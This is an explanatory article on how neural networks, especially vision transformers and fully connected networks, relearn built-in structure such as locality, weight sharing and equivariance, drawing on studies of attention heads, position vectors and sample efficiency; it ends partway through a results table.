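# How neural networks relearn structure that their designers left out

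## What an inductive bias is, and what counts as relearning one

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. Training changes the weights until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. Many functions can fit the same examples but give different outputs for inputs that the examples do not cover. An inductive bias is an assumption, built into a model or its training, that favors some of these functions over others.

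For decades, designers wrote such assumptions into the architecture, the fixed plan of a network's calculations. Networks for photographs combined each pixel with its neighbours first, because neighbouring pixels tend to belong together. The transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, has fewer built-in assumptions. Yet trained transformers often behave as if they had some of the missing ones. Vision models develop local attention, and language models form "induction heads" that copy earlier patterns. To call this relearning, we need to know which assumption the design lacked and what evidence would show that the network had acquired it.

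### Two curves through the same points

Suppose the training data consist of two points, (0, 0) and (1, 1). The line y = x and the parabola y = x² both fit them. At x = 3 the line gives 3 and the parabola gives 9, and nothing in the data favours either answer. A program that can only draw straight lines will answer 3, and its restriction to straight lines is its inductive bias. More data does not remove the problem. A third point at (2, 4) rules out the line, but the curve y = x² + c·x(x − 1)(x − 2) passes through all three points for any value of c.

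Tom Mitchell gave the usual definition of bias in 1980, quoted in *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025): "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the training examples. This covers more than architecture. *Neural Redshift* (2024) also counts the optimisation method, the objective and any regulariser, a term that penalises some solutions during training. Data augmentation, or training on transformed copies of the examples, is another source of bias, as *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) notes, because it requires knowing which changes leave an example valid. For example, a designer who adds rotated pictures of cats assumes that a rotated cat is still a cat. A designer can therefore take an assumption out of the architecture and put it back through the data.

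A good assumption reduces the data a program needs, but a bad one causes errors that more data can't fix. *The Technology of Outrage* (2024) gives the example of a program that can only fit lines. If the true relationship is a line, two points are enough to find it, but if it is a parabola, the program will stay wrong however many points it is given.

### Locality, weight sharing and symmetry

Locality and weight sharing both concern how a network calculates. Locality is the assumption that an element, such as a pixel, word or atom, depends mostly on elements near it. Weight sharing means using the same learned weights at every position, so once a network has learned to detect vertical edges, it can detect them anywhere in an image.

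Invariance and equivariance concern how its output responds when the input changes. An invariant output stays the same when something transforms the input. An equivariant output changes in the corresponding way. The textbook *Geometric Deep Learning* (2021) gives formal definitions, which come down to one equation:

f(gx) = ρ(g)f(x)

Here x is the input, g is a transformation such as a rotation, f is the function the network computes, and ρ(g) is the matrix that applies the same transformation to the output. The function is equivariant if the equation holds for every x and every g in the chosen set.

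For example, let x be the arrow from the origin to (3, 1), and let g be a quarter turn anticlockwise, which takes (a, b) to (−b, a). The turned arrow gx ends at (−1, 3). Let f double the length of an arrow. Turning first and then doubling gives (−2, 6). Doubling first gives (6, 2), and turning that also gives (−2, 6). The order makes no difference for any arrow, so doubling is equivariant to rotation. If f instead returns the arrow's length, the result is √10 both before and after the turn. Here ρ(g) changes nothing, so the equation becomes f(gx) = f(x), which is invariance. A function that keeps only the horizontal part of the arrow has neither property, because turning first gives (−1, 0), while turning afterwards takes (3, 0) to (0, 3).

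### What three kinds of layer compute

Neural networks compute in layers. In a fully connected layer, every output has its own list of weights, one for each input. To compute an output, the layer multiplies each input by its weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. For a grey image of 32 × 32 pixels and an output of the same size, this takes 1,024 × 1,024 weights, or about a million. *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks* (Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues, 2018) describes the bias of such a layer as very weak, because any input can affect any output and no weight is reused. If someone scrambled the pixels of every image in the same fixed way, the layer could learn just as well, because its structure doesn't indicate which pixels are neighbours.

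A convolution uses far fewer weights because it slides a small grid of them, the kernel, across the image. At each position, a 3 × 3 kernel multiplies the nine pixels beneath it by its nine weights and adds the results. Each sum includes only nearby pixels, which is called locality, and the kernel uses the same weights at every position, which is called weight sharing. Weight sharing makes the convolution shift equivariant, meaning that, apart from effects at the borders, moving the image two pixels to the right moves the map of outputs two pixels to the right. To get a class label that doesn't depend on position, designers usually add a pooling step that combines the outputs from all positions. Fully connected networks have no such property, which according to *Geometric Deep Learning* is one reason early attempts to use them for pattern recognition failed in the 1970s.

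An attention head decides, for each position, which other positions to take information from. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, built the transformer around it. The input is a set of tokens, such as words or pieces of words, each in the form of a vector. The head proceeds as follows:

1. Three learned matrices turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value.
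2. For a given position, the head takes the dot product of that position's query with every key. It divides each result by √d, where d is the length of the key vectors.
3. A function called softmax turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1.
4. The head adds up the values, each multiplied by its weight, and passes on the sum.

In matrix form this is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V. The original transformer ran eight such heads in parallel in each attention layer. A convolution's designer fixes in advance which positions contribute to an output, whereas an attention head computes how much each position contributes from the content of each input. It can use a word at the far end of a text as directly as the next word.

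Attention still contains assumptions. It shares weights, because the three matrices are the same at every position. It also has no access to word order. Reordering the tokens reorders the keys and values together, and a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. The head therefore computes the same vector for "dog" in "dog bites man" as in "man bites dog". *Self-Attention with Relative Position Representations* (2018) calls the transformer without position information "entirely invariant to sequence ordering", though strictly the transformer is equivariant, because each output moves with its token. Vaswani and colleagues supplied word order by adding to each token's vector a second vector that encodes its position.

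Text-generating models are a partial exception because they contain a causal mask, which hides later tokens from earlier positions. The first position has access to one token, and the tenth has access to ten. *The Illusion of Replacement* (Rezaee, 2026), a review of 186 papers on whether language models can replace specialised architectures, cites a result that this mask alone can let the first layer recover positions.

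### The case for leaving structure out

The best-known argument against built-in knowledge is Rich Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, claims that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit growing computing power have been the most effective by a large margin. In chess, the program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, while most researchers had been trying to encode human understanding of the game. The same happened in Go about 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. Sutton argues that built-in knowledge helps at first, but progress then levels off and the knowledge eventually hinders it. He advises designers to build in only methods that can "find and capture" the complexity of the world, and not to put in by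 hand things such as space, objects and symmetries.

This is a claim about what designers should do, supported by a history of which research programmes succeeded. It leaves open what a successful network contains after training. A network trained on images by a general method might learn its own form of locality, do the same job in an unfamiliar way, or find a shortcut that works only on the test images. Any of these outcomes is compatible with the essay as long as performance keeps rising with computing power.

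The essay's example from vision is also less radical than its conclusion. Sutton writes that modern networks use "only the notions of convolution and certain kinds of invariances", so the winning method of 2019 still had locality and weight sharing built in. A year earlier, Battaglia and colleagues had rejected the choice between hand-built structure and learning and argued that architectures should combine the two.

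### What stays in when designers take structure out

The vision transformer had less built-in structure than the networks in Sutton's example. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, cut each image into square patches, typically 16 pixels wide, turned each patch into a vector, and fed the sequence to a nearly unmodified transformer. At the start of training, the position vectors carry no information about how the patches are arranged in two dimensions. In an image 224 pixels wide, the first patch touches the second on its right and the fifteenth below it, and the network has to learn both facts from data.

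Some built-in structure remains, because cutting the image into patches groups neighbouring pixels before learning begins, and the model applies the same weights to every patch. *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches* (Nguyen, Assran and colleagues, 2024) removed the patches and treated every pixel as a separate token. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the pixel model reached 86.4% accuracy, against 83.7% for a model of the same size with patches of 2 × 2 pixels. A model can therefore do without built-in locality, at least for small images, where the much longer sequence of tokens is practical to process. But the pixel model still shares weights across positions, and Nguyen and colleagues report that removing both locality and weight sharing is "not yet feasible".

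Even a plain fully connected network has a strong bias of another kind. Teney and colleagues gave such networks random weights, without training them, and examined the resulting functions. With the common ReLU activation, which replaces negative numbers with zero, nearly all the functions were simple and smooth. They then built a network with no preference for simple functions. Its random functions looked like white noise, and although it could be trained like any other network, they found it practically useless.

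"Unconstrained" can therefore only mean that the architecture does not enforce the structure under discussion, though it may enforce others. In *Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?* (2024), Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues train a standard transformer to predict the motion of colliding objects. It has no built-in equivariance to rotation, but it is equivariant to the order in which the pieces of an object's surface arrive, because they gave it no positional encodings. They call it "hardly" free of inductive biases.

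### Functional and mechanistic recovery

Functional recovery means the trained model behaves as if it had the missing structure. Mechanistic recovery means researchers can also identify that structure in the model's weights or internal activity. Cognitive science has an earlier version of this distinction. As *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) explains, Zenon Pylyshyn called two systems weakly equivalent if they compute the same function, and strongly equivalent if they also use the same algorithm and functional architecture.

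Behaviour alone cannot always show how a network computes. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) describes a network of four units with feedback loops and a chain in which signals run only forwards. At a certain delay the two respond identically to every input, so no number of trials that set the input and read the output at that delay can tell them apart. Recording a single interior unit distinguishes them, at odds of 20 to 1, in about 17 trials. Rezaee makes a similar point about models that match a specialised architecture's accuracy. Such a model may compute the structure, or it may draw on memorised knowledge or on information that the specialised model never received.

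High accuracy does not even guarantee functional recovery. The model in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) predicted the paths of planets very well, but when the researchers tested how it extrapolated from small amounts of new data, the forces it predicted followed a nonsensical law instead of Newton's. According to *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), gravitational forces did not appear in the model's internal representations even with training sets of up to 20 billion tokens.

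Mechanistic recovery can also be a matter of degree. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) hypothesizes that ordinary training tends to break what should be one piece of internal structure into redundant fragments and tangle them with unrelated functions. If so, a model could respect a symmetry without having any single part that researchers could identify as the cause.

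### Ranking the evidence

A fully connected network trained on pictures shifted by up to four pixels may then seem to tolerate shifts. The weakest evidence that it has acquired shift invariance is a visible pattern in its weights, such as similar edge detectors at many positions. This suggests invariance, but a pattern can exist in a network without affecting its output. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts interpretability findings by the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder, which rises from associations through interventions to counterfactuals. A visible pattern is on the lowest rung, and the paper warns that evidence from one rung does not support claims on the next.

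Measured behaviour is better evidence of relearning. For example, a researcher can shift the test pictures and count how often the predicted class stays the same. The test has to target the structure itself, because a model can have high overall accuracy without it. Rezaee describes how Tan and colleagues shuffled the inputs of three forecasting systems built on language models. The forecasts barely changed, although the order of events is central to forecasting.

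An out-of-distribution test is harder because it uses inputs outside the range seen in training. For example, the researcher might shift the pictures by twelve pixels, farther than any shift in training. A network that had learned to handle each small shift separately would probably fail, so success suggests something closer to a general rule. This is still evidence of functional recovery, since it does not show how the network produces the right answer.

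Interventions give the strongest evidence. The researcher disables the suspected edge detectors and checks whether the tolerance for shifts disappears while other abilities survive. Even an intervention can mislead researchers about what a part does. In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) switched off five attention heads in a language model that was adding and subtracting clock times. The log-probability of the correct answer fell by 1.875, against at most 0.486 on other kinds of task, and restoring the leading head's normal activity over the prompt repaired 82% of the damage. The model needed that head for the general context it carried from the prompt, although these results made it look like the place where the model stores the choice between adding and subtracting. When Quirke copied the head's activity from an addition prompt into a subtraction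 prompt, the score of the addition answer rose by 1.209, but a control copy between prompts that called for the same operation raised it by 1.338.

An intervention's result may also hold only for the inputs on which researchers tried it. Joshi and colleagues point to circuits whose removal suppressed a behaviour on the test set but which proved brittle when the inputs changed. In the shifted-pictures example, the researcher would do best to disable the edge detectors and then repeat the twelve-pixel test.

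## Vision transformers that learn local attention

Besides locality and weight sharing, a convolutional network usually has a hierarchy, in which deeper layers cover larger areas on a coarser grid. The vision transformer that Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced in 2020 has no such hierarchy and keeps the same number of tokens in every layer. Even its first attention layer can connect any patch to any other. Small fully connected networks between the attention layers process each patch separately, with the same weights for all patches, so this part of the model is still local and shift equivariant.

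Dosovitskiy and colleagues used the image grid by hand only twice, when they cut the picture into patches and when they interpolated a trained model's position vectors to fit the bigger grid of larger images. The model kept weight sharing, so the main thing left for it to relearn was locality in the attention layers.

### Nine heads that make a convolution

Attention can only relearn convolution if an attention layer is able to compute one. Cordonnier, Loukas and Jaggi (2019), in *On the Relationship between Self-Attention and Convolutional Layers*, proved that it is. Their construction assigns one attention head to each of the nine pixels under a 3 × 3 kernel. The head ignores what the pixels contain and scores them by position alone:

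score(δ) = −α‖δ − Δ‖²

Here δ is the shift from the pixel that the layer is updating to a candidate pixel, Δ is the head's own target shift, and α sets how sharply the head concentrates on its target. For the head that targets the right-hand neighbour, Δ = (1, 0), so that neighbour scores 0, the four pixels that share an edge with it score −α, and all others score less. After softmax, in a large image, the neighbour receives about 32% of the attention if α = 1 and 99.98% if α = 10.

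A head can compute this score as a dot product. Expanding the square gives −α(‖δ‖² − 2Δ₁δ₁ − 2Δ₂δ₂) − α‖Δ‖². The last term is the same for every candidate, so softmax cancels it. The rest is the dot product of a three-number code for the shift, (‖δ‖², δ₁, δ₂), and the head's vector, −α(1, −2Δ₁, −2Δ₂). Each head then multiplies its pixel by a learned matrix, and the layer adds the nine results, as a 3 × 3 convolution does. In general, K² heads can reproduce any K × K convolution if each head is wide enough to carry all the output channels.

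The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. It also relies on relative position codes, which give the layer the shift between two pixels directly. The 2020 vision transformer instead adds a separate learned vector to each patch and has to learn the shifts from those vectors.

Cordonnier and colleagues therefore trained networks with six attention layers of nine heads each on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In the most restricted version, each head used the formula above and learned only its target and sharpness. The targets started at random around the pixel. By the end of training, the targets in the fourth layer had formed a grid around the pixel, and those in the first two layers stayed close to it. This is weak evidence of relearning, because the formula restricts each head to a compact round spot of attention.

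A second version learned its codes for row and column shifts from random starting values. Some heads in the first two layers, and a few in the third, still settled on single pixels at a fixed shift, while others spread over distant or symmetrical areas. In a third version, the heads could also use the content of the pixels, and only some heads in the second and third layers behaved like parts of a kernel. Accuracy fell as the model had more to learn, from 93.8% in the first version to 91.8% in the second and 87.1% in the third. ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, reached 93.8%. Cordonnier and colleagues attribute the last drop to the difficulty of training a model with many more weights.

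Another of their experiments suggests that a complete convolution is unnecessary. They allowed the heads' attention spots to stretch into ellipses, and some became thin stripes or spread evenly over the whole image. They then removed 15 of the 54 heads, which left five of the six layers unable to express a 3 × 3 kernel. After a few more rounds of training, accuracy returned to its previous 93.4%.

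Cordonnier and colleagues also prove that an attention layer can compute an exact convolution even if no head singles out one pixel, as long as weighted combinations of the heads' attention patterns can. The heads could therefore be blurred and overlapping, and a researcher who looked at them one at a time would miss the convolution.

### A map of the image in the position vectors

Dosovitskiy and colleagues compared their model's trained position vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point in the same direction. Nearby patches had similar vectors, and so did patches in the same row or column. The model had learned roughly how the patches were arranged in the image, although it received them only as a numbered list.

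Giving the model the patches' two-dimensional layout by hand did not improve accuracy. Dosovitskiy and colleagues compared several kinds of position code by fitting a simple classifier to the model's output with five images per ImageNet class. Learned vectors gave 64.2% accuracy, while vectors with separate parts for row and column gave 64.0%, as did relative codes. Dosovitskiy and colleagues suggest that a grid of 14 × 14 patches is small enough for any of these methods to learn easily. The exact pattern of similarities between the learned position vectors changed with the training settings.

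The model needs little position information for this task. In the same test, it still reached 61.4% accuracy without any, when the image was an unordered set of patches. Nguyen and colleagues found a similarly small loss in a model trained fully on ImageNet, from 82.8% to 81.2%. High classification accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a model has learned how an image's patches fit together.

### Heads that attend nearby

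A map in the position vectors makes locality possible, but the attention heads still have to use it. To check whether they do, Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured each head's attention distance, which is the average distance from a patch to every patch in the image, weighted by attention. For example, a head that puts 75% of its attention on the patch itself and 25% on a patch 16 pixels away has an attention distance of 4 pixels.

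In the lowest layers, some heads attended to most of the image, while others attended only to small regions at or near the patch being processed. Attention distance grew with depth, and most heads in the upper half of the network attended widely. Dosovitskiy and colleagues also built hybrids, in which a convolutional network processes the image before the transformer does. Strongly local attention was less pronounced in these hybrids, which is consistent with local heads serving the same function as early convolutions.

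In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021) tested that idea more directly. They used centered kernel alignment, which calculates how similar every pair of images is within each of two layers, then scores how well the two sets of similarities agree. The most local heads in the transformer's first block matched the lower layers of a ResNet best, and the match weakened steadily for heads with longer attention distances.

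Whether local heads appeared depended on the training data. Large models trained on JFT-300M, Google's in-house set of about 300 million images, had a mix of local and global heads in their lowest layers. When Raghu and colleagues trained such models only on ImageNet, which has 1.3 million images, the lowest layers did not learn to attend locally, and the models were much less accurate. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that a model with 307 million weights reached 76.5% accuracy on ImageNet after training on ImageNet alone, 85.2% after training on a related set of 14 million images, and 87.1% after training on JFT-300M.

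Raghu and colleagues take this as a sign that early local processing is important for strong performance. The comparison can't establish that local processing matters, because the larger dataset changed both locality and accuracy, and it could have improved accuracy in other ways.

Learning local attention doesn't always require a huge dataset. In *ConViT*, d'Ascoli, Touvron and colleagues (2021) followed the training of DeiT-S, a vision transformer with 22 million weights and training settings tuned for ImageNet alone. They measured nonlocality, the attention distance in patches averaged over a layer's heads. It fell in all 12 layers during the first few passes through the data, then stayed low in the lower layers and rose again in the upper ones. ImageNet was therefore enough for this model to learn local attention. But the model was much smaller than those of Raghu and colleagues and its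 training settings were different, so the two studies don't show which of these differences mattered.

### Starting from convolution instead

If training favours locality, a network that starts out local should stay local. d'Ascoli and colleagues tested this with a modified transformer called ConViT. In its first ten layers, each head mixes two kinds of attention:

attention = (1 − g) × content attention + g × position attention

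Each head learns its own gate g, a number between 0 and 1 that starts at about 0.73. The position attention starts in the arrangement of Cordonnier and colleagues, with each head attending to a different neighbour. The layers therefore act much like convolutions at first, but they can change during training.

ConViT's ten convolution-like layers all became less local during training, especially the first layer and the last few. In layers 6 to 10, the average gate fell to zero, so the heads there practically ignored position. In layers 1 to 5, some heads kept high gates, and the second layer in particular remained fairly local. DeiT's ordinary layers started out global and became more local, but ConViT was still the more local of the two at the end of training, so the final amount of locality depends on the starting point as well as on the images.

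The convolutional start helped most when data were scarce. With 5% of ImageNet, the small ConViT reached 47.8% accuracy, compared with 34.8% for DeiT-S. With the full dataset, ConViT reached 81.4% and DeiT-S 79.9%. Part of the gap comes from size, since this ConViT has 27 million weights and DeiT-S has 22 million, but ConViT was also more accurate when the two models were the same size.

d'Ascoli and colleagues also froze the attention in ConViT's first ten layers and trained only the rest. With the convolutional start, the frozen model reached 78.6% on ImageNet, close to the 79.1% of an ordinary transformer with trained attention. With a random start, it reached only 73.7%. On a tenth of the data, the frozen local model even beat the ordinary one, by 54.3% to 47.8%. This is better evidence that locality is useful than the correlation in Raghu and colleagues' models, because here the researchers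 set the attention pattern themselves.

### Heads for a fixed neighbour

A convolution kernel treats the pixel on the left differently from the pixel on the right, whereas a head that spreads its attention evenly around a patch can detect only that some feature is nearby. A short attention distance therefore does not by itself make a head part of a convolution. To look for direction as well as distance, Walmer, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *Teaching Matters*, averaged the attention maps of every patch in 5,000 images after shifting each map so that its patch lay at the centre.

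The averages showed several kinds of local head. Some attended almost only to the patch itself, some to a soft area around it, and some along a row or column. Others attended to a neighbouring position in one fixed direction, such as the patch directly above. These "offset" heads resemble those Cordonnier and colleagues had constructed.

Walmer and colleagues examined six models with the same architecture, trained in different ways. One learned from class labels and another from image captions. Two learned to recognise different views of the same picture, and two learned to fill in hidden parts of pictures. All six had offset heads. Walmer and colleagues conclude that vision transformers need these heads, because the architecture has no other easy way to check whether one feature lies directly above or beside another. Finding the heads in all six models shows that they are a common solution,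 but to show that they are necessary, someone would have to disable them and measure how much worse the models perform.

### A proof that training finds the groups

None of these observations explains why a model trained only to predict labels should learn locality. Jelassi, Sander and Li (2022) worked out an explanation for a simplified case in *Vision Transformers provably learn spatial structure*.

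They suppose that an image consists of D patches, divided into groups of C patches each. The correct label depends on the groups: one function processes each group separately, and the results add up. The groups may be compact squares, but they can also consist of patches scattered over the image. A model performs "patch association" if its position vectors reveal the groups. For every patch i in a group S, with position vector pᵢ, the following must hold:

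the C patches j with the largest dot products pᵢ · pⱼ are exactly the members of S

In the synthetic data that Jelassi and colleagues use, one group of patches in each image carries the signal. Every patch in that group contains the same feature, multiplied by the image's label, +1 or −1. Patches in the other groups usually contain only noise, but occasionally one contains the feature with a random sign. These stray features can outnumber the real ones, so a model that adds up the whole image will often be wrong. Jelassi and colleagues prove that any model that applies one function to a weighted sum of the patches misclassifies at least one image in eight.

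Suppose there are 16 patches in four groups of four, and the label is +1. The signal group contains four features of +1, and the other groups contain two, two and one features of −1. The total is 4 − 5 = −1, which gives the wrong label. If each patch attends evenly to its own group, the patches in the signal group compute an average of 1, and those in the other groups compute −0.5, −0.5 and −0.25. Cubing these averages before adding them shrinks the smaller values much more than the large one. The sum is then 1 − 0.125 − 0.125 − 0.016, or about 0.73, which gives the correct label.

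The model in the proof works in this way. It has one layer and one head, and it raises each patch's result to an odd power of at least three before adding. Its attention depends only on position, never on content. Instead of the position vectors themselves, it learns a table of attention scores that stands for their dot products, along with a detector for the feature. Training adjusts both by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the weights in the direction that reduces the error. Jelassi and colleagues divide the process into three stages:

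1. The detector grows while the attention scores barely change. The model attends almost evenly to all patches, so it is no better than a weighted sum of the image.
2. The attention scores between patches of the same group grow. Those between different groups change far less, because patches in the signal group agree with the label and with one another, while stray features elsewhere have random signs.
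3. With the evidence now collected by group, the detector grows again until the error almost vanishes.

Jelassi and colleagues first prove this for unlimited data and a convenient starting point, then extend it to a random start and a finite number of examples that grows as a power of the patch size. The learned groups also reduce the number of examples needed for a new task that has the same groups but a different feature. That number grows as a power of the logarithm of D, compared with a power of D for a method that starts without the groups.

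The main simplification is attention that ignores content, but for photographs, a fixed pattern of positions can do much of what attention does in a very small vision transformer. On ImageNet, such a model reached 68.9% accuracy with position-only attention, against 71.9% with ordinary attention.

### Good performance without the groups

Jelassi and colleagues also prove that, for the same synthetic data, a one-layer transformer can have negligible error even though its position vectors get the groups entirely wrong. For every patch, the C most similar position vectors all belong to patches outside its group. A model can therefore solve the task without learning the structure, so low error does not show that it has learned it. In their proof that a transformer does learn it, gradient descent from a particular kind of starting point leads the model to the structure.

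In the other result, training did not produce local structure, even though the rule behind the labels was local. Jelassi and colleagues filled every patch with independent Gaussian noise, so neighbouring patches were unrelated, and used a small convolutional network to label the images. A one-layer vision transformer trained on these images reached a low test error, but the similarities between its position vectors looked random. Jelassi and colleagues attribute this to the lack of spatial structure in the inputs, and they leave open which kinds of data would be sufficient for local structure to appear.

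This definition of patch association is narrow because it considers only the dot products of the position vectors. A full transformer multiplies these vectors by learned query and key matrices before it compares them, so its attention could group patches even if the vectors themselves don't show the groups. A model that fails the test for patch association may therefore still have learned the groups.

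### Shuffled photographs

If the structure comes from the data, changing the layout of the images should change what the model learns. Jelassi and colleagues divided CIFAR-100 photographs into square blocks, from 2 × 2 to 32 × 32 pixels, and rearranged the blocks the same way in every image. They trained two convolutional networks and a vision transformer with 2 × 2 patches on the rearranged images.

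The convolutional networks did badly when the blocks were small, because the pixels under a kernel no longer came from the same part of the image. The transformer's accuracy was the same for every block size. This follows from the design, since the shuffle moves whole patches and the model starts with no assumption about their order. The position vectors are more informative. After training on shuffled images, each patch's vector resembled those of patches scattered across the grid. When the researchers undid the shuffle on this map of similarities, the scattered patches formed compact neighbourhoods.

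The transformer had learned which patches were neighbours in the original photographs, although it never received a photograph with its patches in the original order. Its assumption therefore differs slightly from the one built into a convolution, which treats pixels as related because they are close on the grid. The transformer learns which positions are related, and in ordinary photographs these happen to be the close ones.

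### One token per pixel

The pixel model of Nguyen and colleagues lacks even the locality that patches provide, and it learns all its position vectors from scratch. Besides the CIFAR-100 result already described, they compared pixels with 2 × 2 patches on several other tasks.

| Task | Measure | 2 × 2 patches | Single pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet at reduced resolution, large model | Accuracy | 75.6% | 76.9% |
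| Recognising 102 kinds of flower | Accuracy | 45.8% | 46.3% |
| Estimating depth in indoor scenes | Error (lower is better) | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| CIFAR-100 after practice at filling in hidden parts | Accuracy | 87.4% | 87.7% |
| Generating images | Distance from real images (lower is better) | 4.16 | 4.05 |

The pixel models were better on all the tasks, though mostly by small margins. The depth result is notable because that task requires spatial understanding. The generation result is a less clean test than the others because the model worked on a compressed version of each image, one eighth as wide and high, so each token already summarised an area of the picture. The scores don't show how the pixel models succeed, since a model could reach them with local heads or with some other arrangement.

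Using single pixels as tokens takes far more computation than using patches. An image of 224 × 224 pixels has 196 patches of the usual size but 50,176 pixels, which is 256 times as many tokens. Because attention compares every token with every other, this means about 65,000 times as many comparisons. If a model is limited to 196 tokens, single pixels are the worst choice, since the image has to shrink to 14 × 14 pixels. But with the image size fixed at 64 × 64, accuracy rose every time Nguyen and colleagues made the patches smaller. They conclude that the vision transformer of 2020 surpassed earlier pixel-based transformers because it could handle higher resolution, not because of locality.

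According to Nguyen and colleagues, designers have nevertheless kept building locality into most modern vision architectures, including those meant to have few assumptions, usually by using patches. Some models also use fixed sine and cosine position codes, which give nearby patches similar codes from the start. Nguyen and colleagues themselves recommend patches for practical use because they greatly reduce computation, though with some loss of accuracy.

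### Parts of convolution that stayed or never returned

Weight sharing cannot count as relearned, since even the pixel model has it. Another experiment by Nguyen and colleagues suggests how much weight sharing matters. They swapped the same pairs of pixel positions in every ImageNet picture, then cut the pictures into tokens of 256 pixels. With nearly all pixels out of place, accuracy fell from 82.8% to 57.6%. Shuffling had not hurt the transformer in the experiment of Jelassi and colleagues, because it left every patch intact, but here it broke up the patches. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that this damaged weight sharing as well as locality, because the model applies the same weights to every token even though the pixels are no longer arranged the same way in each one.

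Some of the locality in a trained vision transformer also comes from the architecture. A residual connection adds each layer's input to its output, so information about a patch passes upwards at that patch's position. *Are ViTs as global as we think* (2024) describes this as a fast pathway with a strong bias towards the patch directly below. Raghu and colleagues measured which pixels influence a token and found that the central patch had a strong influence after the residual connection, but a much weaker one on the attention layer's output before it. Researchers who measure only the influence of pixels could therefore mistake this built-in bias for learned locality. Attention distance avoids this problem because it uses only the attention weights.

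Vision transformers only partly relearn the hierarchy of a convolutional network. Attention tends to widen with depth, but even after training, some heads cover most of the image from the first layer on. The area that influences a position grows gradually from layer to layer in a ResNet, whereas in the transformers that Raghu and colleagues studied, it became much more global about halfway through the layers.

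The order of local and global processing also depends on the training method. All six models that Walmer and colleagues studied had more global heads in the first layers than in layers 3 to 6. After that, attention became more global again in the models that learned from labels, captions or matching views. In the two models that learned to fill in hidden parts of images, attention stayed more local until the later layers.

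## Whether image data alone produces convolution

A vision transformer shares weights across positions before training starts, so it can't show whether images alone would produce both locality and weight sharing. A fully connected network starts with neither, so it is a harder test. If it is wide enough, it can compute any convolution when most of its weights are zero and the rest repeat the same values at each position, but training may not find those weights.

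### The permutation argument

A fully connected network learns equally well if someone shuffles the pixels of every image in the same fixed way. Li, Zhang and Arora (2020), in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*, give the reasons:

1. Shuffling a first-layer unit's pixels and weights together leaves its weighted sum unchanged. Pixels (5, 1) with weights (2, 3) give 13, and so do pixels (1, 5) with weights (3, 2).
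2. Gradient descent changes each of these weights in proportion to the pixel it multiplies. A network with shuffled pixels and shuffled weights therefore receives the same changes in shuffled order, and it still matches the original network after every step.
3. The starting weights are independent random draws from one distribution, so any shuffled set of them is as likely as the original set.

On average, then, the network is equally accurate with and without the shuffle, even though the shuffled photographs look like static to a person. If it develops local filters, it must have learned which pixels belong together from the statistics of the images, such as which pairs of pixels tend to have similar values. On shuffled photographs, the same filters would appear with their pixels scattered, much as the vision transformer's position vectors were scattered after training on shuffled patches.

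The argument also covers momentum and the adaptive methods Adam and AdaGrad, but not data augmentation, because shifting or cropping a photograph uses the pixel grid.

### The cost in examples

Li and colleagues use this symmetry to prove that a fully connected network can need far more examples than a convolutional one. In one of their tasks, each image is a ring of d pixels, two white and the rest black. The white pixels are adjacent in one class and separated by one black pixel in the other.

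Suppose pixels 7, 8 and 9 are black in all the training images. Swapping pixels 8 and 9 in every image then leaves the training set unchanged. But the same swap turns a test image with white pixels 7 and 8 into one with white pixels 7 and 9, which belongs to the other class. A learning method that ignores pixel order has to treat the two images alike, so it does no better than chance on them.

Any such method needs at least d/10 examples to bring its expected error down to 25%, where d is the number of pixels. A small convolutional network needs at most about log₂(1/δ) + 2 examples to make no errors, with probability 1 − δ, however large the image is. For 1,000 pixels and δ = 1%, the fully connected network needs at least 100 examples and the convolutional network needs at most about 9.

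The gap is larger for plain gradient descent from Gaussian starting weights. The distribution of these weights is the same in every direction of the input space, so applying the same rotation to every input does not affect how well the network learns. A rotation can replace each pixel with a mixture of all the pixels, a much more drastic change than a shuffle. Li and colleagues study the task of classifying lists of 2d random numbers by whether the squares of the first half add up to more than those of the second half. On this task, the number of examples a fully connected network needs grows at least as fast as d², whereas a convolutional network needs a fixed number for a given accuracy.

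These proofs apply to constructed tasks and do not give the size of the gap for recognising objects in photographs. As a partial check, Li and colleagues labelled CIFAR-10 photographs by whether the red or green values were larger overall, and the convolutional networks again did better. Convolution's advantage also depends on the task. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (Favero, 2025) shows that very wide convolutional networks can avoid the usual steep rise in the number of examples needed as inputs get larger, if the function they are learning is local.

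### Training that removes small weights

Early results on real photographs were discouraging. *Towards Learning Convolutions from Scratch* (Neyshabur, 2020) cites a 2019 study by d'Ascoli and others, who found that ordinary training has difficulty reaching the weights that express a convolution. The best earlier accuracy Neyshabur found for a fully connected network on CIFAR-10 was 78.62%, which required heavy data augmentation and a separate round of pretraining. Another group had trained fully connected networks to imitate a convolutional one and reached 74.3%.

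Neyshabur separated the effects of locality and weight sharing. He started with a network of one convolutional layer followed by two fully connected layers. He then let the convolution's weights differ from position to position, and finally connected every unit to every pixel. The last version had about 256 million weights.

| Network and training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | House numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
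| Convolution | 87.1% | 62.5% | 93.4% |
| Local connections without weight sharing | 85.9% | 62.0% | 94.0% |
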